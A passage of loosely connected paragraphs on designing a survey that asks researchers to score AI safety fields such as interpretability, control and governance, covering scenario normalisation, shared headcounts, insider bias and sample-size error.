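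A second version could change only one feature, such as making the AI honest but prone to slop. Any change in a person's scores would then come from that feature. To combine the scenarios in the expected-value formula, the organisers would also have to ask how much good the best choice in one scenario does compared with the best choice in the other. Otherwise, 100 points could mean a large effect in the first scenario and almost none in the second.

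The survey should ask separately how much one more governance researcher could change the chance of reaching a better scenario, because the given scenario fixes the company's lead and rules out an agreement. All respondents should also see the same headcounts. If one person thinks control has 40 researchers and another thinks it has 100, their scores may differ even if they agree about everything else.

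Survey respondents should score every field and say which one they work in. Suppose half of them work on interpretability and give it 90 points, while the other half give it 50. If everyone gives control 60, interpretability wins with an average of 70, even though everyone outside the field prefers control. Publishing the outsiders' scores separately would reveal this.

However, outsiders may know too little to judge. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) cites Roytburg and Miller's finding that researchers working on AI's social judgement and those trying to prevent takeover mostly cite their own group. The paper also argues that "alignment" covers several aims, so a survey would need to define "other alignment research". Short briefings by a defender and a critic of each field would help respondents judge work they rarely read.

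Asking about five fields instead of 105 areas loses detail, but it makes a small sample much more useful. If individual scores typically differ from the average by about 30 points, a field's average has a standard error of 15 points with four respondents and about 4 points with 53.
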